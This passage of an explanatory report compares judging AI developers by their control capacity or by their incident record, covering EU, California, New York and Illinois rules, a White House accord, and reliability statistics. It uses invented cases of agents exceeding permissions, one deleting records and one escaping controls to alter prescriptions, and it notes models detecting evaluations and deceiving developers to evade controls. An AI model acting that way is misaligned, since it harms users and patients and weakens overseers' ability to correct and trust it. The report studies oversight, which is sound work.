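# Judging AI developers: their capacity to control their systems versus their track record

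## What does it mean to judge a developer on its capacity or on its record?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts their number in the United States at five to ten, and the cost of producing a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The models write software, answer questions in most fields and increasingly work as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. Some of the harms people fear from them are severe, such as large cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. Regulators, business customers and insurers therefore have to decide how far to trust a given developer, mostly from outside the company.

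Two kinds of evidence can help people judge an AI developer. Control capacity is the developer's demonstrated ability to notice harmful behavior by its AI systems, report it to someone who can act, contain the damage and stop the system. Track record is what people have observed the developer's systems do in tests, in internal use and after release.

Control differs from oversight, though writers on AI often use the two words interchangeably. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) borrows a definition of control from the literature on company boards: "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". It uses "oversight" to mean watching and reviewing, often after the event. An alarm that alerts an employee to odd behavior is oversight, and it prevents harm only if the employee can act on it. A developer with excellent alarms therefore also needs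 someone with stop authority, the right to halt a training run, an internal use or a public release.

Judging developers by capacity and by track record can lead to opposite conclusions, as two invented developers show. Northmoor monitors nine-tenths of its AI agents' work and keeps an engineer on call at all hours with authority to shut an agent down. In March, while tidying a customer's database, one of its agents deleted records it had no permission to touch. An alert reached the engineer in six minutes and she stopped the agent, but the customer lost a day's orders. Southwick monitors one-tenth of its agents' work, has nobody on call at night, and lets only its head of product halt a system. It has never reported an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system caused harm or clearly exceeded its permissions. A regulator that could inspect only one of them would choose Northmoor if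 it judged by track record and Southwick if it judged by capacity.

Southwick's record is also clean partly because its controls are weak. Suppose each company's agents overstep twenty times a year, and monitors catch everything they cover. Northmoor will then count about eighteen cases and Southwick about two. Serious harm to outsiders will probably surface at either company, because customers complain. But Southwick is likely to miss misbehavior inside the company, as well as near misses, which could have caused serious harm but didn't.

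### Policies, controls, tests and results

Claims about a developer's safety tend to blur the differences between written policies, controls that exist, controls that someone has tested, and observed results.

Northmoor publishes a frontier safety policy, a document in which a developer says which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. In it, Northmoor promises that any alert about an agent will reach an engineer within fifteen minutes. The promise is useful because outsiders can later hold the company to it, but a firm could publish the same promise without installing anything. The control exists once the monitoring software runs and an engineer is on the rota. Its coverage, the share of the developer's AI activity to which it applies, also matters, since Southwick can truthfully claim to have a monitor however little it covers. To test the control, someone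 plants a fake violation on a Sunday night without warning the shift, and measures whether the alert arrives, how fast, and whether the engineer acts on it. The observed result is what happened in March.

Inspectors in older industries have found it hard to check more than the first of these. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration checked the safety plans of fish processors. Its inspectors came once a year and looked at a single product line. In about half the visits that line was not running, so they only read the paperwork. The same doubt applies to AI developers' published safety policies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, notes that many companies have published such frameworks and that it remains to be seen whether real accountability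 follows.

A test of a model before release belongs with the track record, even though it can look like a control. Evaluators give the model a task, perhaps one with an opportunity to cheat, and record what it does. This shows how the model behaved under those conditions, but not what the company would do if the model failed. Conditions after release may differ, and Bommasani and colleagues report evidence that models can often detect an evaluation, in which case the test may understate the danger. A test of a monitoring team, by contrast, measures capacity. The tester supplies the bad behavior and observes how people and their tools respond, so even a team that catches every planted violation hasn't shown how often the model itself misbehaves.

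A developer's capacity and its record are not fully separate. Good model testing takes skilled staff and managers who act on the results, so a serious testing program is some evidence of capacity, even though its scores are evidence of behavior. Safeguards can also be part of the system being tested. Manheim and Homewood count training a model to withhold harmful output as control. An evaluator who tests a model together with its filter measures their combined behavior and needs to report which safeguards were on.

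### Three ways to regulate

Regulators of food, chemicals and cars have faced a similar choice for decades. Coglianese and Lazer divide a firm's activity into planning, acting and output, and sort rules by the stage at which they intervene. Prescriptive rules, which they call "technology-based", dictate what the firm does at the acting stage. Performance-based rules set a required result and let the firm choose how to reach it. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, by Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, gives the example of a government that can either require every new car to carry a particular catalytic converter or set a limit on emissions. Under management-based regulation, Coglianese and Lazer's main subject, the regulator requires a firm to plan for and manage its risks, and judges it on how well it does so.

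| Type of rule | What it requires | An AI example | Where it is said to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | A given technology or step | Run a named test protocol before each release | Firms operate alike and their technology is stable |
| Performance-based | A given result | Keep harmful answers below a fixed rate in a standard test | The regulator can measure the result cheaply |
| Management-based | Planning for risks and managing them | Write, follow and update a plan for detecting and stopping dangerous behavior | Firms differ or change fast, and results are hard to measure |

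Management-based rules mostly judge capacity and performance-based rules mostly judge results, but the result a performance-based rule requires can itself be a capacity. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, part of a 2018 US study of high-hazard industries, lists among its performance-based examples a rule that a building's operator demonstrate the ability to evacuate everyone within a designated time. A rule that an AI developer's monitors must catch a certain share of planted violations within ten minutes would have the same form. According to the National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, people also often call a rule "performance-based" when it only obliges a firm to have a management program and requires no particular outcome.

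Coglianese and Lazer use a small model to explain why management-based rules depend heavily on enforcement. Let C be the cost of planning and M the payoff from carrying out the plan, which the firm learns only after planning. Without regulation, a firm plans if the expected value of M exceeds C, and carries out the plan if M turns out to be positive. If either condition fails, the regulator has to set a penalty larger than the firm's loss from complying. They think the most common case is that both fail.

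The model also implies that regulation can discourage a firm from planning. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million. The expected payoff is $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that planning uncovers a measure that helps only the public, and that the regulator would then force the firm to adopt at a cost of $2 million. The expected payoff falls to minus $100,000, and the firm prefers not to plan. Ball and Ramakrishnan see the same danger in AI: if discovering a dangerous property in a model triggers legal consequences for the developer, the developer has a reason to avoid investigating.

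Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue for management-based regulation of AI because general-purpose models have too many uses, and change too fast, for a regulator to fix the right design in advance. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) likewise find that specific rules for frontier AI are clearer and easier to enforce than broad principles but soon go out of date. Performance rules are difficult for a different reason, which is that the outputs that matter may be too numerous or too ill-defined for any outsider to monitor. Coglianese and Crum make exceptions for narrow systems, such as AI-assisted car brakes, which can be tested in the same way as any other brake.

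Frontier AI should be easier to regulate than the older cases in one respect, because it involves only five to ten companies. A regulator could conceivably approve each company's safety plan in advance, which is hopeless for the more than 25,000 facilities covered by the US workplace rule on chemical accidents. But expertise would still be scarce, and having inspectors on site does not by itself make up for that. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its safety plan, because they lacked the training to assess the plan itself.

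### Regulating the company or the model

A related dispute is whether the law should regulate models or the companies that develop them. Model-based regulation applies to any model with certain features. Company-based regulation, which Ball and Ramakrishnan call "entity-based", applies to any firm of a certain kind and can cover everything the firm does.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example of the model-based approach is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and, after an amendment, cost over $100 million. That month OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from extra computation while answering rather than from a larger training run. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's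 threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on a company's spending instead, for instance $1 billion a year on AI research and development, because frontier companies change more slowly than models do.

Their deeper argument is that safety often depends on what the developer does rather than on any property of the model. A developer might let a rival state steal a powerful algorithm, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal check. They think a widely used AI system is more like a financial product than a drug, because it needs constant monitoring against new attacks. Regulators can approve drugs product by product because a drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous through something the manufacturer does next. With financial products, regulators supervise the bank itself, because its failure can make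 a safe product risky overnight.

A company could split itself up to stay under the spending line, though courts and banking regulators have long experience with that tactic. Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that a rule aimed at the largest firms will miss dangerous capabilities if they spread to many smaller developers, and they admit they have no very good answer to it.

Company-based regulation can cover a developer's security, staff vetting and internal use of its systems, and most of what a regulator can examine in those areas is capacity. But a regulator could still judge a company purely on its incidents, so this kind of regulation does not by itself settle the choice between capacity and record.

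### The case for each side

Those who favor judging developers on capacity start from harms that are too severe to wait for. Bommasani and colleagues point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. They also discuss the "evidence dilemma" from an earlier international report on AI safety, which is that acting early on thin evidence may prove useless, while waiting for good evidence may leave a society unable to respond. Liability after the fact does not remove the problem, because a firm may believe that an accident will never happen, and the National Academies add that bankruptcy limits what it could pay if one did. Statistically, it would also take a discouraging number of months without an accident to show that a rare disaster is unlikely.

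The speed of change is another reason to judge developers on their capacity. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that developers adjust their models almost weekly, so last year's record describes systems that no longer exist in that form. He proposes that private bodies, licensed by government, certify developers against a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over what customers do with their models. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, also wants policy to focus less on outputs and outcomes and more on the entities that build AI. Coglianese and Crum also favor judging capacity, but they would let past performance decide how strict the supervision should be. For example, a system with a history of leaking sensitive data would face more frequent monitoring or need a regulator to approve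 its management plan.

The case for judging a developer on results starts from the fact that it can write a plan, appoint a committee and file reports without making anything safer. Coglianese and Lazer, who are sympathetic to management-based rules, warn that firms may treat planning as a "paper exercise" or simply "go through the motions". Results are harder to fake, at least where outsiders can see them. Judging by results also leaves a firm free to find a cheaper or better method than the one its regulator had in mind, and Coglianese and Lazer accept that performance rules will generally cost less than prescriptive ones wherever the government can measure the outcome. A commentary in Fortune (2026) comes close to this position on AI. It argues that no certifier can foresee what a system will do with a tool that did not exist when the system was certified, and that governments should treat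 AI somewhat as they treat driving or medicine, with basic qualifications, continuous evaluation in the real world, and rules about harm and duty of care.

Early evidence from food safety partly supports both sides. The Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations of the planning rules in 44, mostly because the plant had not finished analyzing its hazards. Over roughly the same years, salmonella in inspected meat fell by about 10 to 60%, depending on the product. Perhaps even sloppy planning helps, or perhaps something else was making meat safer; Coglianese and Lazer stress that the figures do not control for other causes. Fifteen years later, the National Academies still found a lack of systematic research on which type of rule works and when.

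A regulator who looks only at results will penalize Northmoor. This is partly fair, because a customer lost a day's orders despite Northmoor's good monitoring, but it lets Northmoor improve its figures by monitoring less. A regulator who looks at capacity will scrutinize Southwick instead. If that regulator accepts documents as proof, Southwick can catch up within a month by hiring someone to write them. Southwick would find it harder to pass if an inspector planted a violation at two in the morning and checked whether anyone stopped it.

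## What do current laws and agreements judge developers on?

None of the main laws and agreements on frontier AI requires the two-in-the-morning test that Southwick would fail. Most of them require the developer to write, publish and follow its own frontier safety policy. California, New York and Illinois can fine a developer for breaking its policy, but for an incident itself, their laws require only a report. The European Union's regulator has more room to act on what a model does. The White House accord of September 2026 commits six companies to check their own controls and hire outside auditors, but carries no penalty.

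### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties for providers of general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained the power to enforce those duties only a year later, on August 2, 2026, as Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Acting through its AI Office, the Commission can now investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

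Article 55 places the strictest duties on providers of models that the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out these duties in more detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. A provider that follows the Code is presumed to comply with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), other providers may show compliance in another suitable way.

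The Code's first commitment is about capacity. A signatory has to create, implement and update a safety framework that sets out how it ensures that the risks from its models are "acceptable". Requiring acceptable risk goes beyond requiring a plan, because a company could follow a thorough plan and still leave too much risk. But the Code largely lets the company decide how much risk to accept, as long as it gives a justification.

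The ninth commitment deals with results. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a signatory must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The signatory must describe the harm, the model's part in the chain of events, the corrective action and the root cause, so its report also provides evidence about its controls.

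Signatories must also look for incidents in press reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a way to report them. This would help with a company like Southwick, whose own monitors miss most of what goes wrong, though it would not uncover misbehavior that stayed inside the company. The law firm act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. If the Commission keeps to this, companies should have less reason to avoid looking for incidents.

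Articles 91 to 93 of the Act let the AI Office check all this. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information, which mostly reveal plans and capacity. Under Article 92, it can gather evidence of how a model behaves by evaluating the model itself or appointing independent experts to do so, with access to source code. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk and, as a last resort, to restrict or recall the model. The Office can base such an order on either kind of evidence and can issue it before anyone is hurt.

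However, Article 92 lets the Office examine only the model directly, not the company around it, so the Office would learn about Southwick's missing night shift mainly from documents. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) mentions a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside frontier labs, which might fill that gap.

Martino Lena's main complaint is that the Office judges companies by criteria they chose themselves. Her first example is a capability test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous request, OpenAI scored the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This choice was cautious, and OpenAI disclosed it. But another company could presumably score refusals as failures, report a less capable model, and satisfy the Code just as well. She wants the Office to publish a list of the points where developers make such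 judgment calls and require them to explain each one.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, signed in 2025 and in effect since January 1, 2026, bases developers' duties on the computing used to train their models and on their revenue. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. If a developer of such a model has annual revenue above $500 million, it has the heaviest duties. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same thresholds.

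*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the idea behind SB 53. Because frontier companies hold most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims. The law is also meant to generate evidence for later policy, which may be why it collects information about results without requiring developers to achieve any particular result.

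SB 53's central duty concerns capacity. A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework", the statute's term for a frontier safety policy. It must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model could become dangerous, the company's response to incidents, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of using models inside the company. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of these topics. For instance, a developer must explain how it responds to incidents, but may choose any response time and need not give anyone stop authority. Earlier proposals would have required outside audits and, for certain systems, a "kill switch", according to the law firm Steptoe in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

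Other provisions concern results. When it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries could be important because customers never see how a company uses its models internally. But no score disqualifies a model. The developer must carry out the assessments its policy describes and report on them truthfully.

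A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow:

- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or tampering with them, if someone dies or suffers injury as a result;
- loss of control of a model, again if it causes death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", a term that starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage;
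- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause clearly covers near misses. Northmoor would not have to report the deleted customer records. On a plain reading, a developer also would not have to report an agent that broke into another company's computers and caused a few million dollars of damage, unless the agent had also deceived the developer in the way described. Ziosi and colleagues list sufficient information about serious incidents among the things California still has to secure.

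The public will also learn little from these reports about any one developer's record. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and the yearly summary the state must produce from January 2027 will contain only anonymized, aggregated information. New York and Illinois do the same. Business customers and insurers who want to compare two companies' incidents will need other sources.

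California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53. A large developer commits a violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own policy. Having an incident is not itself a violation. Penalizing developers for breaking their own policies gives them a reason to promise less, since a vague policy is hard to break. A developer may also weaken its policy at any time if it publishes the new version within 30 days and justifies the change, though bad publicity may deter some developers from doing so.

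New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is nearly a copy of California's law. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, rather than California's 15 days, with the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. Repeat violations can carry penalties of up to $3 million each. California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's can start earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so a developer that monitors little may never trigger either.

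New York also creates an office to administer the law, which developers will fund, inside the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement only identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, so it requires no proof of capacity or results. The office's power to make rules may matter more in the long run, since the RAISE Act lets it consider requiring further information after an incident.

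The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually known as SB 315, is the first US state law to require audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same reporting deadlines and fines as New York's. The duties to have a safety policy and undergo a yearly audit begin on January 1, 2028.

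A large developer must hire an independent third-party auditor with access to technical experts. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor gets unredacted versions of what the developer has published and anything else reasonably necessary. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict the auditor's notes. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for them. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

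Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees this as a shift from requiring companies to document their risk management to requiring them to show that it works as intended. The assessment of internal controls supports that reading. An auditor who takes "empowerment" seriously will have to ask who can actually stop a system, and no other state law comes as close to judging control capacity directly. But it is still a compliance audit. If Southwick's policy promised to monitor a tenth of its agents' work and keep nobody on call at night, an auditor could truthfully report that Southwick had complied with it. The auditor could also describe the controls as poor, but SB 315 attaches no fine to a poor assessment.

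### The White House accord

The United States has no comparable federal law, and President Trump opposes one. On September 29, 2026, he and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI instead signed a voluntary accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

The accord is almost entirely about capacity. As Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies agreed to adopt controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, meaning how far the models behave as their developers intend. They also agreed to give oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking into other systems. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that an independent external auditor assesses whether these controls work, and a committee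 of each company's board evaluates the reports of internal and external auditors. None of the reported steps requires a company to tell the government about an incident.

The accord had no deadlines until the White House published them in December. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. An auditor could start work a month before there are any standards to audit against. Since the standards are internal, each company will presumably write its own.

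Critics have focused on enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and nobody has announced a penalty for breaking it. There is also no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan points out, so a company could meet the December date by signing a contract. Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told reporters that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was skeptical of relying so heavily on self-policing and cited recent hacking incidents involving AI models.

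The signatories reply that the accord is a first step. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it was not the only thing the companies would ever do, and the text says "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. Their reply has some merit, because the companies have promised something no state yet requires. California and New York do not require an outside auditor, and Illinois will not until 2028. But Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had previously promised to. The accord may also have a little legal force, because a developer that falsely claimed to have the promised controls might break California's ban on misleading statements about how developers manage catastrophic risk.

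### Two developers under each instrument

Suppose Northmoor and Southwick are both large enough for all of these laws to apply, every provision is in force, and both companies have signed every voluntary agreement. A hospital uses a Northmoor agent to manage its pharmacy. One night the agent escapes its controls and changes several prescriptions. The alert reaches an engineer within the promised fifteen minutes and she stops the agent, but two patients have already taken the wrong dose and become seriously ill. Northmoor has followed its policy throughout. Southwick's policy promises a safety engineer on duty at all hours, but the company has never hired one for the night shift. Nobody has been harmed as of yet at Southwick.

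| Instrument | What it judges | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum penalty | Northmoor: kept its policy, patients hurt | Southwick: broke its policy, nobody hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code (enforceable since August 2, 2026) | Both | 2 to 15 days, by severity | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | Must report; may face an investigation and orders; fine only if it breached the Act | May face an investigation and orders; fine only if it breached the Act |
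| California's SB 53 (January 1, 2026) | Capacity; results only as reports | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million per violation | Must report; no fine | Fine |
| New York's RAISE Act (January 1, 2027) | Capacity; results only as reports | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million | Must report; no fine | Fine |
| Illinois' SB 315 (January 1, 2027; policy and audit from 2028) | Capacity, with a yearly audit; results only as reports | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million | Must report; no fine | Fine; auditor must describe the breach |
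| White House accord (deadlines from December 31, 2026) | Capacity | None | None | Auditor and board committee may review | Auditor and board committee may review |

In the three states, Northmoor owes the authorities only a prompt and honest report. The patients could still sue under ordinary law, because each statute leaves a developer's other legal duties in place. Southwick has broken the law in all three states, but an attorney general would have to find out before enforcing it. In California, an employee would probably have to report the violation, and the state protects safety staff who do. In Illinois, the auditor should notice the empty shift within a year.

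Even then, the fine may be too small to change Southwick's decision. Coglianese and Lazer's model implies that a penalty works only if it exceeds what the firm saves by not complying. Suppose a properly staffed night shift costs $2 million a year and Southwick expects a 50% chance of getting caught. The expected fine for a first violation is then at most $500,000, so leaving the shift empty is cheaper. The calculation would change if the state counted several violations or the news drove customers away. In New York and Illinois, a second offense could also bring a $3 million fine.

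The EU's maximum fine is much higher. If Southwick had a turnover of €1 billion, it could be fined up to €30 million. But the Code is voluntary, so breaking a policy written under it does not automatically break the Act. Southwick would find it harder to rely on the presumption of compliance, and the AI Office could treat the unstaffed shift as a sign that the company had failed to reduce its risks. Northmoor is less secure in the EU than in the states, because the Office can ask whether fifteen minutes was ever fast enough for an agent that handles medicines, and can order Northmoor to do better even though it kept its promise.

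Under the accord, Southwick's auditor would probably discover the empty shift eventually and tell the board committee. The committee could order the company to hire someone, or note the finding and take no further action. Northmoor's committee would have the same freedom after the hospital accident.

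## How much can a developer's record prove?

Southwick has never reported an incident. How much that should reassure a hospital choosing a supplier, or an insurer setting a premium, depends on how often the company's systems have run, how many of those runs somebody checked, and how rare failures must be for the hospital or insurer to accept the risk.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails on a fixed share p of its runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of n runs in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. A long streak without failures would be very unlikely if p were large, so an observer who sees one can rule out large values of p. By convention, statisticians rule out any value that would produce such a streak less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n, because the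 natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This result is called the rule of three.

After 1,000 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If customers use the agent a million times a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need 3 million clean runs. It could collect those in three days of real use, but only if someone checked every run.

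Medical researchers use the rule when a drug trial turns up no cases of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to pooling such studies, recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. *Missing data as data* illustrates thoroughness with a city survey in which nobody reports a burglary. If 99% of residents answered, burglary is at least rare there, but if only 10% did, the zero is much weaker evidence of that.

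The same applies to monitoring. Suppose Northmoor and Southwick each report 1,000 agent runs without a violation. Northmoor watched 900 of them, so the upper bound on its violation rate is about 0.33%. Southwick watched only 100, so its bound is 3%, even if it chose those runs at random.

The runs must also be independent. If an evaluator runs each of 50 tasks twenty times, and the agent tends to handle a given task the same way every time, the thousand runs provide little more evidence than 50 independent runs, and the bound is about 6%.

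The bound is an upper limit, and the true failure rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule can make side effects nobody has observed look more common than they are. An agent with 1,000 clean runs may fail only once in ten million, but 1,000 runs are too few to show that.

### Testing for very rare failures

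For severe harms, a bound of 0.3% is far too high. Aviation engineers most often quote a requirement for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that even this leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

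Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculated how long it would take to confirm this kind of figure by testing. They took a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or one failure every 10 billion hours on average. Engineers would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure if they tested one copy, or 114 years if they tested 10,000. A single failure would still give a very poor estimate of the failure rate. Confirming the figure by the rule of three would take about three times as much testing, with no failures.

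Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a military-style command and control system. By the 40th failure, the testers had run it for 6,380 units of time and could expect it to run for about 289 more before failing again. By the 130th, they had run it for 74,364 units and could expect about 1,054. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the system less than four times as reliable. Testers find and remove the frequent faults first, which leaves the rare ones. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

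A repair can also introduce a new fault, and nothing limits how bad that fault might be. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only apparent way to become confident in a repair is to run the program for a long time afterwards without the repair causing a failure.

AI developers have one advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run an enormous number of copies. A million agents working around the clock would accumulate 10 billion hours in about 14 months. But developers adjust their models almost weekly, as Ball observes, so few models would last that long unchanged. Someone would also have to check all the work, and a million copies of one model doing similar tasks are far from a million independent trials.

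Regulators sometimes approve a system without this kind of proof. *Design for validation* reports that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, an airliner that depends on software to fly, although the authority's head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify the software. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining test results with other evidence, such as evidence of good engineering practice, lets engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not as high as the most critical systems require.

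### A clean year and a year with an incident

A regulator may only want to know whether a developer is well controlled or weak, which is a more modest aim than proving a rate of one in a billion. Suppose severe incidents happen at an average rate of 0.02 a year (one every 50 years) at a well-controlled developer and 0.2 a year (one every five years) at a weak one. Suppose also that they follow a Poisson process, meaning they occur independently and at a constant average rate. Before looking at the record, the regulator thinks the two possibilities equally likely.

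The chance of a year with no incidents is e^(−rate), which is 98% for the well-controlled developer and 82% for the weak one. After a clean year, by Bayes' rule, the probability that the developer is well controlled is 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.82), or about 54%. The chance of at least one incident in a year is 2% for the well-controlled developer and 18% for the weak one, so after a year with an incident, the probability that the developer is well controlled is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.18), or about 10%.

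The clean year raised the regulator's probability by four percentage points, while the incident lowered it by forty. A developer would need about twelve clean years to raise the probability to 90%. If it had an incident in its first year, it would need about twelve clean years afterward to return to 50%.

Years without an incident are weak evidence of good control here because even developers with poor control usually have them. A clean record over T years multiplies the odds that a developer controls its systems well by e^(dT), where d is the difference between the yearly incident rates of developers with poor and good control. When both rates are small, d is small too. An incident divides the odds by roughly the ratio of the two rates, which can be large even when both rates are small. The table repeats the calculation for other rates, always starting from even odds.

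| Severe incidents a year (well controlled / weak) | Probability of "well controlled" after a clean year | After a year with at least one incident | Clean time needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 / 0.02 | Just over 50% | 9% | 122 years |
| 0.02 / 0.04 | Just over 50% | 34% | 110 years |
| 0.02 / 0.2 | 54% | 10% | 12 years |
| 0.2 / 2 | 86% | 17% | 15 months |
| 2 / 20 | Over 99% | 46% | 6 weeks |

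A clean record becomes informative once the period is long enough that a weak developer would average about one incident or more. For the rarest disasters, no regulator will ever have enough clean years. When incidents are so common that even a well-controlled developer averages two a year, a single incident means almost nothing, and the regulator should look at the total. If a weak developer would average 20 a year, seven or fewer incidents in a year point to the well-controlled developer and eight or more to the weak one.

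The second row shows how a regulator could overreact to an incident. If weak developers have only twice as many incidents as good ones, a year with an incident still leaves a one-in-three chance that the developer is well controlled. The result also depends on the starting odds. At the original rates, a regulator who began 90% confident in a developer, perhaps because of a good audit, would still be about 50% confident after a year with an incident.

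### Why AI records are harder to read

The calculation relies on three assumptions that don't hold well for AI: the rates stay constant, both developers' systems do the same amount of work, and every severe incident comes to light.

A developer's rate can change with every new model. A small repair to an ordinary program can introduce a serious fault, so retraining a model surely can too. Some of the old record still counts, because the company keeps its staff, its monitors and most of its training methods. Suppose the regulator therefore gives each past year half the weight of the year after it. Even an endless clean record then counts as only two years, and in the original example the probability of "well controlled" never rises above 59%.

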